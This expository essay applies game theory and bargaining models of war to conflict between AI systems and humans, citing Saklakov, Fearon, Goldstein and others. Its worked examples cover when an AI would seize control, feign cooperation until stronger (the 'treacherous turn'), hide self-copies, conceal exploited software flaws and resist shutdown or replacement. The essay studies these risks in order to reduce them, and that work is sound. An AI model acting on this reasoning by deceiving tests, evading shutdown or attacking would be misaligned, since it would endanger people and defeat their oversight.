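Saklakov assumes that any attempt to take control succeeds. The paper does not work out what happens if an attempt might fail, but the model is easy to extend. Suppose the AI has a chance *p* of victory, failure leaves it with nothing, and the attempt itself does not reduce its reward. Confrontation is then worth *p* × 99*r*, which is more than 50.25*r* only if *p* is above about 51%. So even an AI that would give up nearly 49 steps' reward for a certain victory should turn down a 50% chance of victory that requires no such sacrifice.

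The chance it needs depends heavily on how often humans shut AIs down. This table shows the results of the same extension for other values of *h*, with a discount factor of 0.99.

| Chance of shutdown per step (*h*) | Value of cooperation | Highest cost worth paying if victory is certain | Chance of victory needed if the attempt costs nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91.0*r* | 8.0*r* | 92% |
| 1% | 50.25*r* | 48.75*r* | 51% |
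| 10% | 9.2*r* | 89.8*r* | 9% |
| 100% | 1*r* | 98*r* | 1% |

The chance of success an AI needs before seizing control serves its goals better than cooperating falls from 92%, if humans shut down one cooperative AI in a thousand at each step, to just over 1% if shutdown is certain. An off-switch protects people from a system they have caught misbehaving, but using it freely on systems that behave well gives those systems more reason to attack. Saklakov adds that humans who foresee an attack have a reason to use the switch first.

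Other changes to the assumptions make attack less attractive. If failure were as bad for the AI as losing 50 steps' reward, it would need a 67% chance of victory in the 1% case, up from 51%. Saklakov also assumes that an AI in control is perfectly safe. If rival AIs or accidents gave it a 0.5% chance of destruction at every later step, control would be worth only about 66*r*, and the AI would need a 76% chance of victory. This supports Barnett's point about other AIs, since a successful takeover would not necessarily end the danger from them.

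### How far ahead the AI looks

An AI with a discount factor of 0.99, which Saklakov describes as very far-sighted, values a reward 69 steps away half as much as the same reward now. If each step is a day, 69 steps is only about ten weeks.

A more patient AI is much more dangerous in this model. With a discount factor of 0.9999 and the same 1% chance of shutdown, cooperation is worth about 99*r* and control 9,999*r*, so a 1% chance of victory is enough to make seizing control the better choice. The chance of victory an AI needs is roughly (1 − γ) / (1 − γ + *h*), which falls towards zero as the AI becomes more patient. This result depends on the threat of shutdown never going away. If the AI expected people to trust it more over time, patience would give it a reason to cooperate.

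At the other extreme, an AI has a discount factor of 0.5 and faces a 50% chance of shutdown at each step. Confrontation is worth 1*r* to it and cooperation is worth 1.33*r*, so it would not take control even at no cost. Such an AI might be fairly safe, but Saklakov notes that it might also be bad at long tasks.

How patient future AIs will be depends partly on what companies want them to do. Carlsmith observes that an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to use any computing power it steals. He sees no strong commercial reason to build AIs that care about the entire future. But people will want AIs that can help a company grow over five years or manage retirement savings, and those tasks require some patience. An AI could also come to care about the very long term by accident. For instance, developers might train it to avoid causing harm, and it might start caring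 about preventing harm in the distant future too.

The more patient an AI is, the stronger its aversion to harming people must be to stop it from seizing control. Saklakov represents an aligned AI as one for which confrontation has an enormous or even infinite cost, so that it never fights, whatever the chance of shutdown. A limited aversion can also be enough. In the example with a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown, an aversion worth 49 steps' reward prevents a takeover, even if victory is certain and takeover would cost the AI nothing else. With a discount factor of 0.999, the aversion has to be worth about 908 steps' reward. An aversion strong enough to restrain an AI built for short tasks might therefore not restrain one built to plan for decades.

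### Modest wants and caution

An AI's goals also determine how much it would gain from controlling everything. Forethought considers an AI that values twice the resources twice as much and has a 50% chance of conquering the universe. Ignoring any losses from fighting, humans would have to offer it more than half of the universe to make cooperation the better choice.

Suppose instead that an AI's goal takes one millionth of those resources and it has no use for more. With a 50% chance of victory, it should prefer a guaranteed millionth to an attack, because the attack has an even chance of leaving it with nothing. A guaranteed millionth would still be enough if its chance of victory rose to 99%, whereas an AI that values resources in proportion to their amount would then want more than 99% of everything in return for not attacking.

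In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010), Carl Shulman argues that whether an AI attacks depends on how it values cooperation compared with successful and failed aggression. An AI with a plausible but uncertain ability to threaten humanity would have less motive for conflict than a very powerful one. If nobody can build robustly safe AIs, Shulman suggests building ones whose demands people could satisfy with few resources.

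Modest goals do not guarantee peace, though. An AI that needs only a millionth of the universe's resources should still attack if it thinks there is a 95% chance that humans will let it have that share and a 99% chance that it could take it. Bostrom's paperclip AI, for example, wants almost nothing but takes over the world to be slightly surer of getting it.

Forethought proposes training AIs to be cautious about resources, whatever else they turn out to want. The paper's ideal is an AI whose satisfaction from wealth *w* follows the formula

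*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−α*w*),

where α controls how quickly extra money loses its value. Satisfaction rises with wealth but can never exceed 1. If *w* is in dollars and α is 0.01, a few hundred dollars provide nearly as much satisfaction as the whole universe.

Suppose this AI has a 50% chance of a successful takeover and gets nothing if it fails. It thinks there is only a 51% chance that humans will pay what they promise. Rebellion is worth 0.5 to it, and an offer of *x* dollars is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01*x*)). The offer is worth more than rebellion if *x* is at least about $394, which comes to about ten cents a day if the AI discounts later payments by 10% a year. If it were 90% sure that humans would pay, the minimum would be about $81.

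The paper acknowledges that an AI that prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of ruling the universe may seem a little silly. But much milder risk aversion would also help. If the AI's risk aversion, α, were 10,000 times smaller, it would be almost indifferent to risk when gambling over $1,000, yet an offer of about $3.94 million would still keep it from rebelling. That is about $1,000 a day, which Forethought expects to be far less than the value of a day of superintelligent work. Too much risk aversion could also cause problems, because the AI might prefer a nearly certain theft of $10 to a larger but less certain payment.

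Offering payment stops working when an AI thinks it is more likely to win than to be paid. No sum of money will then change its choice, so payment may not influence a high-power AI. Forethought responds that less powerful AIs will probably exist first and could help make the later ones safe. Even a system that will become extremely powerful has to go through earlier stages of training, when it might suspect that an apparent chance to rebel was a test.

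Developers would also have to succeed in making AIs cautious. They can afford to train AIs only on small gambles, so the caution would have to carry over to astronomically large ones. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether it does, using a small language model.

### Waiting until the odds improve

Caution might only delay an attack, because an AI that refuses to fight at 50% odds of winning may be willing to fight at 99.9%. In a forum discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, one critic suggested that cautious AIs might do nothing, or accept deals, until AIs took over later.

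Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak, and does so more skilfully as it becomes smarter, then attacks without warning once it is strong enough. *Treacherous Turn*, a reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum, explains that a weak agent may cooperate because it benefits from trade, and stop once it can get more of what it wants by force, so it need not have been hostile from the start.

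Bostrom imagines how this could mislead careful people. Over many years, self-driving vehicles and military robots cause fewer accidents as they become more intelligent, and everyone concludes that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a far more general system in isolation, find that it behaves well, and release it. Bostrom argues that greater intelligence makes AI safer only up to a point, after which it makes AI more dangerous.

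Shulman's argument that weaker AIs have less motive to fight leads to the same difficulty. If an AI with poor odds has little reason to attack whatever its goals are, its good behaviour is weak evidence about those goals. Suppose developers think a new system is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and know that an aligned system would always pass their tests and a misaligned one would fail only 10% of the time. If the system passes, the probability that it is aligned rises only from 50% to about 53%. Tests are more informative if they can make an AI believe it has a real chance of taking control, because a patient misaligned AI and an aligned one would then act differently.

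In Saklakov's model, an AI that is ever going to attack should do so immediately, because victory is certain and the AI would lose as much by fighting later as by fighting now. Saklakov acknowledges that the analysis would be more complex if waiting made victory more likely or reduced the AI's losses.

Suppose, in a further extension of the model, that an AI has a 20% chance of victory now and will have a 90% chance in 20 steps if it is still running. Failure again leaves it with nothing, its discount factor is 0.99, and the chance of shutdown is 1% per step. Attacking now is worth 19.8*r*, cooperating for ever is worth 50.25*r*, and cooperating for 20 steps and then attacking is worth about 76*r*, so the last plan is the best. The AI should attack immediately only if its present chance of victory is above 77%.

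Waiting is also dangerous for the AI, though. Its developers may replace it, discover what it wants, or retrain it. Retraining would leave the system running but might change its goals, which could be as bad as shutdown for an AI that cares about its current ones. If such risks bring the combined danger to 5% per step, the plan to wait 20 steps is worth only about 38*r*. An AI with even odds of winning should then attack at once, which is worth 49.5*r*. If the danger is 1% per step, the same AI should wait.

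This reasoning assumes that an AI loses everything when it is replaced, which may not be true. Bostrom points out that an AI might not mind being terminated if it expected the programmers to give its successor similar goals. It might even malfunction on purpose in a way that seemed to teach its developers something valuable, so that they would trust the next system more. The prospect of replacement gives an AI a reason to act early only if it expects its successor to have different goals.

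That pressure could also help humans. An AI that expects to lose its chance may attack while its odds are still poor, and people may catch it. The forum discussion of Forethought's paper includes an argument against making AIs cautious, because AIs that are indifferent to risk are more likely to attempt takeover early, when they are very unlikely to succeed. Whether this is a good policy depends on how accurately developers estimate the odds. If they believe an AI has a 1% chance of winning and the true figure is 30%, provoking early attempts could lead to the takeover they were trying to prevent.

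## Disagreement about who would win

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in 1973 that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. In Fearon's $100 example, fighting costs each person $20. If both people are sure they would win, each expects $80 from a fight and won't accept less, and there is no way to split $100 that gives both of them $80.

Milder optimism can have the same effect. Suppose a war between an AI and humans would destroy a fifth of the disputed resources (*d* = 0.2), and each side puts its own chance of victory at 0.7. Each then expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the resources from fighting and will not settle for less. The two demands add up to 1.12, so no division satisfies both. If the sides agreed on the odds, the bargaining range would be 0.2 wide.

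### How large the disagreement has to be

Let *p*₁ be the AI's estimate of its own chance of victory and *p*₂ the humans' estimate of the AI's chance. The AI demands *p*₁(1 − *d*) and humans demand (1 − *p*₂)(1 − *d*). No settlement can satisfy both if these add up to more than 1:

(1 − *d*)(1 + *p*₁ − *p*₂) > 1

Dividing both sides by 1 − *d* and then subtracting 1 gives

*p*₁ − *p*₂ > *d* / (1 − *d*).

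When *d* is 0.2, the AI's estimate has to exceed the humans' by more than 0.25. In the example it exceeds theirs by 0.4. (The condition that Goldstein prints contains a slip. Read literally, it would rule out a settlement even if both sides agreed that the AI had a 70% chance.)

| Cost of war (*d*) | Gap in estimates above which no settlement is possible |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 |
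| 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 or more | no gap is large enough |

If a war would destroy half of everything, two sides that were both certain of victory could still agree to split the resources equally. But a quick war fought mostly through computer networks might destroy very little, and then a disagreement of two percentage points about their chances of winning could prevent a deal.

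Disagreement about who would win prevents a settlement only when the sides are optimistic about their own chances. If the AI put its chance of winning at 0.3 and humans put the AI's chance at 0.7, both would be pessimistic. Each would accept as little as 0.24 of the resources, leaving more than half to bargain over. Mistakes that both sides share do not prevent a settlement either. If both believed the AI's chance was 0.7 when it was really 0.2, they could still make peace, though humans would concede too much.

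### How rational opponents can disagree

Blainey attributed this optimism to national moods and a refusal to face reality. Fearon asks whether rational leaders could make the same mistake. War is complicated, so analysts on each side might draw different conclusions from the same facts, but Fearon counts that as a limit on their rationality. Game theorists usually assume that fully rational agents with the same information assign the same probabilities, so such agents can disagree only if each knows something the other does not, such as the quality of its own troops or what its allies will do.

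Even then, each side should realise that its estimate leaves out whatever the other side knows. Fey and Ramsay (2007) use this point to object to Blainey in *Mutual Optimism and War*. They argue that an opponent's readiness to fight is evidence that it has reasons for confidence, so a rational side that sees this readiness should become less confident. They prove that mutual optimism cannot cause a war between fully rational sides if war is wasteful, it happens only when both prefer it to a settlement, and both can see that it is about to start. An AI's surprise attack would not meet the last two conditions, since humans would neither choose it nor see it coming.

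Slantchev and Tarar (2011) reply in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* that Fey and Ramsay leave out how beliefs lead to fighting. One way they can do so is by leading one side to gamble on how much to offer the other. Suppose an AI knows whether it is weak, with a 30% chance of victory, or strong, with a 70% chance, but humans consider the two equally likely. A war would again destroy a fifth of the resources, and humans can make one final offer.

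- An offer of 0.56 satisfies the AI in either case, and humans keep 0.44.
- An offer of 0.24 satisfies only a weak AI. Humans keep 0.76 if the AI is weak. If it is strong it fights, and they can expect 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. On average they get 0.5.

The low offer is better for humans even though it carries a 50% risk of war. They should make the high offer only if they think the probability that the AI is strong is above about 62%.

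Nobody in this example is overconfident. On average, humans put the AI's chance of winning at 0.5, while a strong AI puts it at 0.7. This gap of 0.2 is below the threshold of 0.25, so a settlement that both would prefer to war exists, but humans risk war by holding out for one in which they concede less. A gap above the threshold makes a settlement impossible, but wars can start well below it. Fearon adds that war can happen even when both sides agree on who would win, because one may misjudge how much the other would mind the losses.

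### Why AIs and humans might misjudge each other

Goldstein argues that an AI's chance of victory would be much harder to estimate than a rival state's. States often fight over land they have fought over before, with weapons that both have used, but AIs and humans have never fought a war. Biological and chemical weapons do not affect software, and the two sides might fight mainly over data and networks, though there is little experience of such fighting. An AI might also make decisions far faster than people can. Its developers do not write its strategies by hand, so they have limited insight into what it would do, especially in situations unlike those it was trained on.

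Developers test what AIs can do, but a percentage of correct answers on a test does not translate into a chance of winning a war. Goldstein's evidence that such tests are flawed comes from papers published in 2023 and 2024. More recent work on narrower questions still finds the tests inadequate. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) calls for tests based on the structure of a whole task, which would show more fully whether a model can guide someone through the task's key elements. Even a good test of that kind would measure only one of the many abilities that matter in a war.

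AI abilities are also uneven. In RAND's *What to Expect from AI in 2026* (2026), William Marcellino, who directs AI tool development at the American research organisation, says AI can be "both brilliant and stupid" and concludes that we will need humans for a long time. Someone who concentrates on the failures will give an AI worse odds in a war than someone who concentrates on the successes. The AI may also have fixed a weakness that its opponents still count on.

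All this makes the odds uncertain, but uncertainty alone does not cause war. Two equally uninformed sides might both guess 50% and settle. Goldstein recognises this and gives further reasons to expect their guesses to differ. AIs and humans may analyse evidence so differently that they draw different odds from the same facts. People who think of AI as a docile tool may also be overconfident, even putting their own chance of victory at 100%. With *d* at 0.2, they would demand 0.8 of the resources, and no deal could satisfy both them and an AI that put its own chance above 25%. They might not even open talks, because they would not see the AI as a party to negotiate with.

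Goldstein offers little evidence that the officials in charge would think this way. By the time an AI could fight a war, those officials might instead be alarmed and overestimate it, which would make a settlement easier to reach.

Specialists already find the human side's odds hard to judge. In a RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines emergency measures that the United States might be able to take quickly and alone against an AI that has spread around the world and threatens a catastrophe. The measures are disabling electronics over wide areas, shutting down the internet, and releasing specialised AI programs to fight the rogue one. Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable. Each would work only under several demanding assumptions, and some would badly damage the society they were meant to protect.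 The AI programs seem relatively more promising but are still speculative, and people could lose control of them too. Nobody could know the real effect of the measures against electronics without using them.

The paper covers an extreme case and leaves out more local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, and attempts to deter an AI or persuade it to stop. Humans could have poor odds in that case but much better odds against an AI they caught earlier. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses another RAND paper that is more hopeful about protecting American infrastructure from a superintelligent attacker. If people who study the question full-time can differ this much, a gap of 25 percentage points between a government's estimate and an AI's would not be surprising.

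A government might not know who it was fighting. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to work out who was responsible. Leaders who blamed a foreign state for an AI's attack would learn nothing from it about the AI's strength.

### Bluffing, hiding and proving strength

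Fearon argues that where private information could cause war, the two sides can't simply tell each other what they know, because each has a reason to lie. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. The German government had expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg" and did not take the warning seriously. In Fearon's model, announcements that a side can make without any sacrifice do not change the risk of war. A weak AI would gain as much as a strong one by announcing that it had a 70% chance of victory, so humans would have no reason to believe either.

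*Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) examines bargainers who know privately what they would get if talks failed. If they always reach an agreement, its terms cannot depend on that private knowledge. In the example of the weak and strong AIs, humans can guarantee peace only by offering 0.56 to both, though a weak AI would accept 0.24. Guaranteeing peace without proof of the AI's strength can therefore require a large concession, so humans might risk the lower offer instead.

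A threat is more believable if making it requires a sacrifice that a weaker side would be unwilling to make. States mobilise troops or sign alliances for this reason, but mobilising can start the war it was meant to prevent. If an AI shut down a power grid for an hour to demonstrate its strength, a government might think the war had already begun.

A side may also want to hide its strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. If "almost certainly" meant 95%, the two sides' estimates of Russia's chances differed by 45 percentage points. No settlement could then have satisfied both sides unless they both expected the war to destroy more than about 31% of what was at stake. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. It repeatedly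 offered compromises, which Russia refused. Japan could not have convinced the Russians by telling them about its army, and explaining its plan of attack would have helped them defeat the attack.

An AI could easily be in Japan's position. Suppose it has found a flaw in the software that runs its opponents' defences, and exploiting the flaw would raise its chance of victory from 30% to 70%. If it demonstrates the flaw, humans will repair it, and the smallest share of the resources the AI would settle for will fall from 0.56 to 0.24. If it keeps the flaw secret, humans will go on believing that its chance is 30%. Neither side has then made an error in reasoning, but their estimates are as far apart as in the first example, and no settlement is possible. Humans have the same difficulty with their own secrets, because showing an AI a hidden defence may make it lower its demands but also reveals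 what it has to get around.

### Would smarter or more transparent agents avoid this?

A highly capable AI might forecast the outcome of a war very accurately, but that would not correct the humans' estimate. If the AI correctly put its chance of winning at 60% and humans put it at 30%, they might dismiss its forecast as a bluff. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that such bargaining failures come from incentives to keep information private, so general progress in AI may not solve them.

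Inspection is a more promising answer. Developers can copy an AI and test the copies, whereas no state would let a rival test its army. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, expect that computer systems could become much better at showing others how they work. If agents can prove their strength, the strongest have a reason to do so. Others then assume that any agent that stays silent is weaker, which gives the next strongest a reason to prove its strength too, and so on. In many cases, the ability to prove strength is therefore enough to lead every agent to reveal it.

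DiGiovanni and Clifton also show how this can break down. In their example, one country offers to split a territory with another, whose army may be weak or strong. The second country has a weak point in one of two places. Inspectors assessing its army would also discover which place it was, and the first country could then attack there. The first country would not attack without knowing the place, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. The second country therefore refuses inspection even if its army is strong. If the first country thinks a strong army is sufficiently unlikely, it makes a low offer, and the second country rejects the offer and fights if its army is strong.

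DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is conditional disclosure, in which each side commits to revealing its secrets only if the other has made a matching commitment to keep to an agreement and not exploit what it learns. Computer programs that can read each other's code could in principle check such commitments. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents with this ability can reach outcomes that waste nothing, even in cases where ordinary disclosure fails, but they note that current systems lack it. They also cite an experiment in which an AI trained to negotiate by trial and error failed to reach agreement with humans more often than one trained to imitate people.

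### When advanced agents would still fight

In their classification of conflicts for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni consider why very capable agents might still fight. They focus mainly on conflict among AIs rather than between AIs and people. They suggest that two AIs could let copies of themselves inspect each other and report only what a deal required. One AI could reveal a secret weapon on condition that the other accepted a lottery with the same odds as a war and promised not to use what it had learned.

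They see several obstacles to such schemes:

- Building a more transparent successor takes time, and an AI that stops to do it may fall behind a rival.
- The ability to start a destructive war may arrive before the ability to inspect an opponent's inner workings.
- In a sufficiently complex system, the only way to learn how willing it is to fight may be to run expensive simulations of what it would do.

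Partial progress could even make matters worse. If AIs became better at binding themselves to carry out threats, they might make more of them.

The analysis also distinguishes wars that are bad for the AIs from wars that are bad only for us. A war counts as bad for the AIs if they would all prefer some other outcome. A war that is bad only for us might, for instance, ruin cities that neither AI valued. Center on Long-Term Risk researchers, who introduced the analysis in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, think such wars are possible but expect that wars which destroy what humans value will usually be bad for the AIs too. An AI that wanted to harm its opponent as an end in itself might also find no outcome better than war. The researchers think such extreme preferences are unlikely, but milder spite would still shrink the bargaining range, so a smaller disagreement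 about who would win could lead to war. Rewarding an AI in training for beating its opponents, rather than for doing well in absolute terms, could produce such spite.

The distinction matters less in a war between an AI and humans, because humans are a party to it and can offer something to avoid their losses. Mohseni allows that the AI might lose nothing from conflict while humans lose a great deal. In Fearon's version of the bargaining model, which counts each side's losses separately, a settlement is ruled out only if the gap between the two sides' estimates exceeds their combined losses. If the AI would lose nothing and humans would lose the equivalent of 0.3 of the resources, the two sides could still settle as long as their estimates were less than 0.3 apart. Humans caught in a war between two AIs might have no such influence, because neither AI would need their agreement.

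Some of the proposed remedies also work less well when one side is human. A government cannot hand over a copy of itself for inspection or put its promises into code that a later government could not change. An AI might therefore remain unsure about humans even if they knew everything about it. A side may also know its opponent's strength without knowing its intentions. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage through AI. Only that state knows whether it would use the advantage to violate a rival's sovereignty, so the rival has to decide whether to fight without knowing. Humans facing a powerful AI could be in the same position.

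Goldstein recommends reducing the risk of misjudgement through better tests of the abilities that matter in war, research into how AIs work internally, realistic wargames, and AIs that analyse evidence as humans do. Better information could prevent a war without giving humans better terms of peace. If humans learned that an AI's chance of victory was 0.9 when they had believed it was 0.3, they would have to offer at least 0.72 of the resources to avoid a fight, three times the 0.24 they had expected.

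## Shifting power and the advantage of striking first

Two sides that agree on each side's chance of winning can still go to war if they expect those chances to change. Such a change is called a power shift, and a war started by a side that expects to be weaker later is called a preventive war. A preventive war can happen even if neither side misjudges anything.

Suppose that humans and an AI must divide a pot of resources worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. The AI's chance of winning a war is 10% now and will be 90% next year. The winner of a war now would take both pots, but the war would destroy a fifth of each (*d* = 0.2).

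- If humans attack now, they can expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from each pot, or 1.44 in total.
- If they stay at peace, they can get at most the whole of this year's pot, worth 1. Next year a war would be worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to the AI, so humans could keep at most 0.28. Peace is worth at most 1.28 to them.

Humans therefore attack, although both sides know the odds and the war wastes a fifth of everything.

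Both sides would do better with a deal than with a war. The AI can expect only 0.16 from a war now, so it would gain by settling for a total of 0.3 over the two years, which would leave humans with 1.7. But humans have no reason to believe the AI would keep the deal, because next year it could get 0.72 by threatening to fight. The AI also cannot compensate them in advance, because they already have all of this year's pot.

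With these figures, humans would keep the peace if they expected the AI's chance of winning to rise no higher than 70%. They would also keep it if the AI already had a 25% chance, however strong it was going to become, because attacking would then gain them too little. But this example covers only two years, and one good year of peace is worth less by comparison when a war would settle a longer period. The table keeps the AI's present chance at 10% and assumes that its chance rises after the first year and then stays the same.

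| Years a war now would settle | Highest later chance of AI victory at which humans still prefer peace |
|---|---|
| 2 | 70% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 10 | 39% |
| 100 | 35% |

These figures assume that war destroys a fifth of every year's pot. Baliga and Sjöström analyse a version in which each side suffers a single loss when war breaks out. In that version, any expected rise in one side's power rules out lasting peace if both sides are patient enough, because a single loss is small compared with an endless stream of resources.

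### AI progress as a power shift

Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons, and some scholars think Germany went to war in 1914 to stop Russia from growing stronger. Goldstein argues that AI could produce larger and faster shifts than these. Language models have improved predictably as developers have used more data and computing power, but some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew. AI systems can also help build better ones, which could speed up progress. A fast shift is especially dangerous because it leaves the declining side little time to find allies, strengthen its defences or reach an agreement.

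Better AI does not automatically raise the AI side's chance of victory, because humans can use new systems for their own defence and one AI's progress may cancel out another's. But shutting an AI down counts as an attack, so a preventive war by humans can be as simple as a developer deleting a promising but untrustworthy model. If shutdown is certain to work and would waste only 2% of the resources, then in the two-year example humans should shut the AI down even if they expect its chance of victory to rise only from zero to 5%.

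An AI can be a declining power too. Suppose it has a 30% chance of victory this year, its developers will replace it next year with a stronger system that has different goals, and a war now would settle the next ten years. Fighting is worth 0.3 × 0.8 × 10 = 2.4 to it. Even if humans gave it all of this year's pot, it would get only 1, because it could not make them give it any more once it was replaced. It should attack unless it trusts them to keep serving its goals after that.

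Humans and today's AIs may both be declining powers relative to the AIs that come next. That gives each a reason to act early, but also a common interest in limiting those later AIs.

### Slower growth and limits on growth

Fearon argued in a 1996 paper that rational opponents can often avoid war by bargaining when power shifts gradually. Adding a middle year to the two-year example shows why. Suppose the AI's chance of victory is 10% this year, 50% next year and 90% in the third year, and that a war at any point settles the outcome for all remaining years.

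In the third year, the AI will demand 0.72. In the second year, fighting over the last two pots would be worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.8 to it, so it needs 0.08 that year on top of the 0.72 it expects later. Humans can therefore get up to 1 + 0.92 + 0.28 = 2.2 from peace. Attacking in the first year is worth 0.72 × 3 = 2.16 to them, so they narrowly prefer peace, even though the AI ends up as strong as before.

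This works only if the shift is slow compared with how long the AI will keep its advantage. If the AI's chance of winning stayed at 90% for a fourth year, attacking at the start would be worth 2.88 to humans and peace at most 2.56. An AI's advantage could last for centuries, so slowing its growth may only postpone the point when humans would do better to attack. The delay could still be useful, because it would give them time to improve their defences and find out what the AI wants.

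Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AI abilities grow and restricting the use of AI to improve AI. If the figures in the table are roughly right, humans would also need to cap how powerful AIs eventually become. In the 100-year case, the cap would have to keep the AI's chance of victory at or below 35%. It would have to bind every developer in every country, and an AI that wanted to improve itself might regard it as an attack.

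### Bargains that change the balance of power

Sometimes the thing in dispute is itself a source of power. For example, Israel and Syria could not easily divide the Golan Heights in 1967 because whoever held the high ground would have an advantage in the next war. The same is true of an AI's off-switch and its right to improve itself, as Goldstein argues.

A side that buys peace by giving up a source of power may face larger demands later. Baliga and Sjöström call this Ethelred's trap, after the English king who paid Danish invaders to leave, but they came back for more. In a numerical example based on their model, an AI holds 10% of the disputed resources. Its chance of victory is 54%, which is 50% plus 0.4 percentage points for each percentage point of the resources it holds. Each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of the resources by fighting.

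War is worth 0.54 − 0.10 = 0.44 to the AI, so it will not accept 10%. But any resources that humans hand over also make it stronger, so it would prefer peace only if it held at least two-thirds of the total, when its chance of victory would be about 77%. Humans expect 0.46 − 0.10 = 0.36 from fighting now, so they will concede at most 64%, which is too little for any single transfer to keep the peace.

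Humans can escape the trap if they hand over the resources a bit at a time and the AI agrees to stay peaceful until the next transfer. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the same relative losses from war, humans would raise the AI's share from 10% to 17%, then to 24%, and gradually towards 67%. They would eventually keep only a third, but because they would give up the rest slowly, peace would be worth over 50% more to them than war.

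Conceding power in small steps fails if power jumps at some threshold. A concession that stops short of the threshold does not satisfy the AI, and one that crosses it is too dangerous for humans, so patient opponents go to war. Giving up the off-switch might cross such a threshold, since an AI that nobody can switch off may be far stronger. Self-improvement looks easier to grant in small steps, with an inspection after each, but it too would have a threshold if one modest improvement let the AI make the next ten by itself.

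### When it pays to attack first

A first-strike advantage is how much more likely a side is to win if it attacks first than if it waits for the other side to attack. This advantage can cause a war even if the balance of power will never change. Baliga and Sjöström call such a war preemptive, to distinguish it from a preventive war against a long-term threat.

Let *a* be the AI's chance of victory if it attacks first and *b* its chance if humans do. The AI can expect *a*(1 − *d*) from attacking and humans can expect (1 − *b*)(1 − *d*). No settlement can give both sides at least what they expect from attacking if

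*a* − *b* > *d* / (1 − *d*).

The same threshold applied to disagreement about the odds, but here the two sides agree about everything. If *d* is 0.2, the threshold is 0.25. If an AI has a 65% chance of victory when it attacks first and a 35% chance when humans do, each side can expect 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 from attacking first, and no division gives both sides 0.52. If the figures were 60% and 40%, each side would need 0.48, but the bargaining range would be 0.04 wide instead of 0.2, so a small misjudgement could eliminate it.

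The advantage of striking first could be very large in a conflict with an AI. While the system runs in one data centre, its developers may be able to stop it with a single command. If it has copied itself around the world, they may be unable to stop it. If its chance of victory were 50% when it moved first and 5% when humans did, a settlement could hold only if a war would destroy at least 31% of the resources at stake.

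Schelling described how fear alone can set off such a war. In his example, a householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, and the burglar might prefer to leave. But each may think that the other is about to shoot, or that the other expects him to shoot, and this gives each a reason to shoot first. Similarly, an AI with no wish to harm anyone might attack because it expected its developers to shut it down out of fear of an attack.

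Precautions can make the fear worse. The political scientist Robert Jervis called this the security dilemma, in which the steps one side takes to protect itself make the other side less safe. An AI that copied itself to outside servers as insurance against deletion would be taking the same step it would take before an attack. Developers who saw this would have good reason to shut it down at once, so an AI that foresaw their reaction would have good reason to hide the copies.

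Even a small chance of meeting a real aggressor can start a war between two sides that would both prefer peace. In the model Baliga and Sjöström use, each side knows how reluctant it is to attack but not how reluctant the other is. Suppose that peace is worth 0.5 to each side, that striking first raises a side's chance of victory from 50% to 80%, and that war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Each side's reluctance further reduces its payoff from attacking, by an amount equally likely to be anywhere between 0.19 and 0.295.

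Attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 0.7 minus the attacker's reluctance. A side whose reluctance is below 0.2 will therefore attack no matter what it expects the other side to do, and there is about a 10% chance that a given side is this willing to attack. That risk is enough to make slightly more reluctant sides attack too, because they would lose heavily if they held back and were attacked. This raises the risk for sides that are more reluctant still, and the fear spreads until everyone attacks.

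The way out is to show peaceful intentions in a way that an aggressor would be unwilling to copy. If each side has to mobilise before it can attack, and the other can see whether it has, the sides most reluctant to fight can show this by refusing to mobilise. Baliga and Sjöström's result implies that some would do so in this example, because real aggressors are rare enough to make the risk worthwhile. An AI might keep no outside copies of itself and let its developers check. In return, they might give up the power to delete it without notice. Both would be taking a risk, and the checks would have to be good enough to find a hidden copy.

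### A game in which both sides attack

Salib and Goldstein model these incentives as a simple game. Humans and AIs each choose either to attack the other side or to ignore it and pursue their own goals. An attacker tries to disempower the other side permanently, since an opponent that survived could regroup and strike back. Each cell of the table gives the payoffs in arbitrary units.

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
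|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If AIs attack, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If AIs ignore humans, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for humans in both cases, and the same is true for AIs. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

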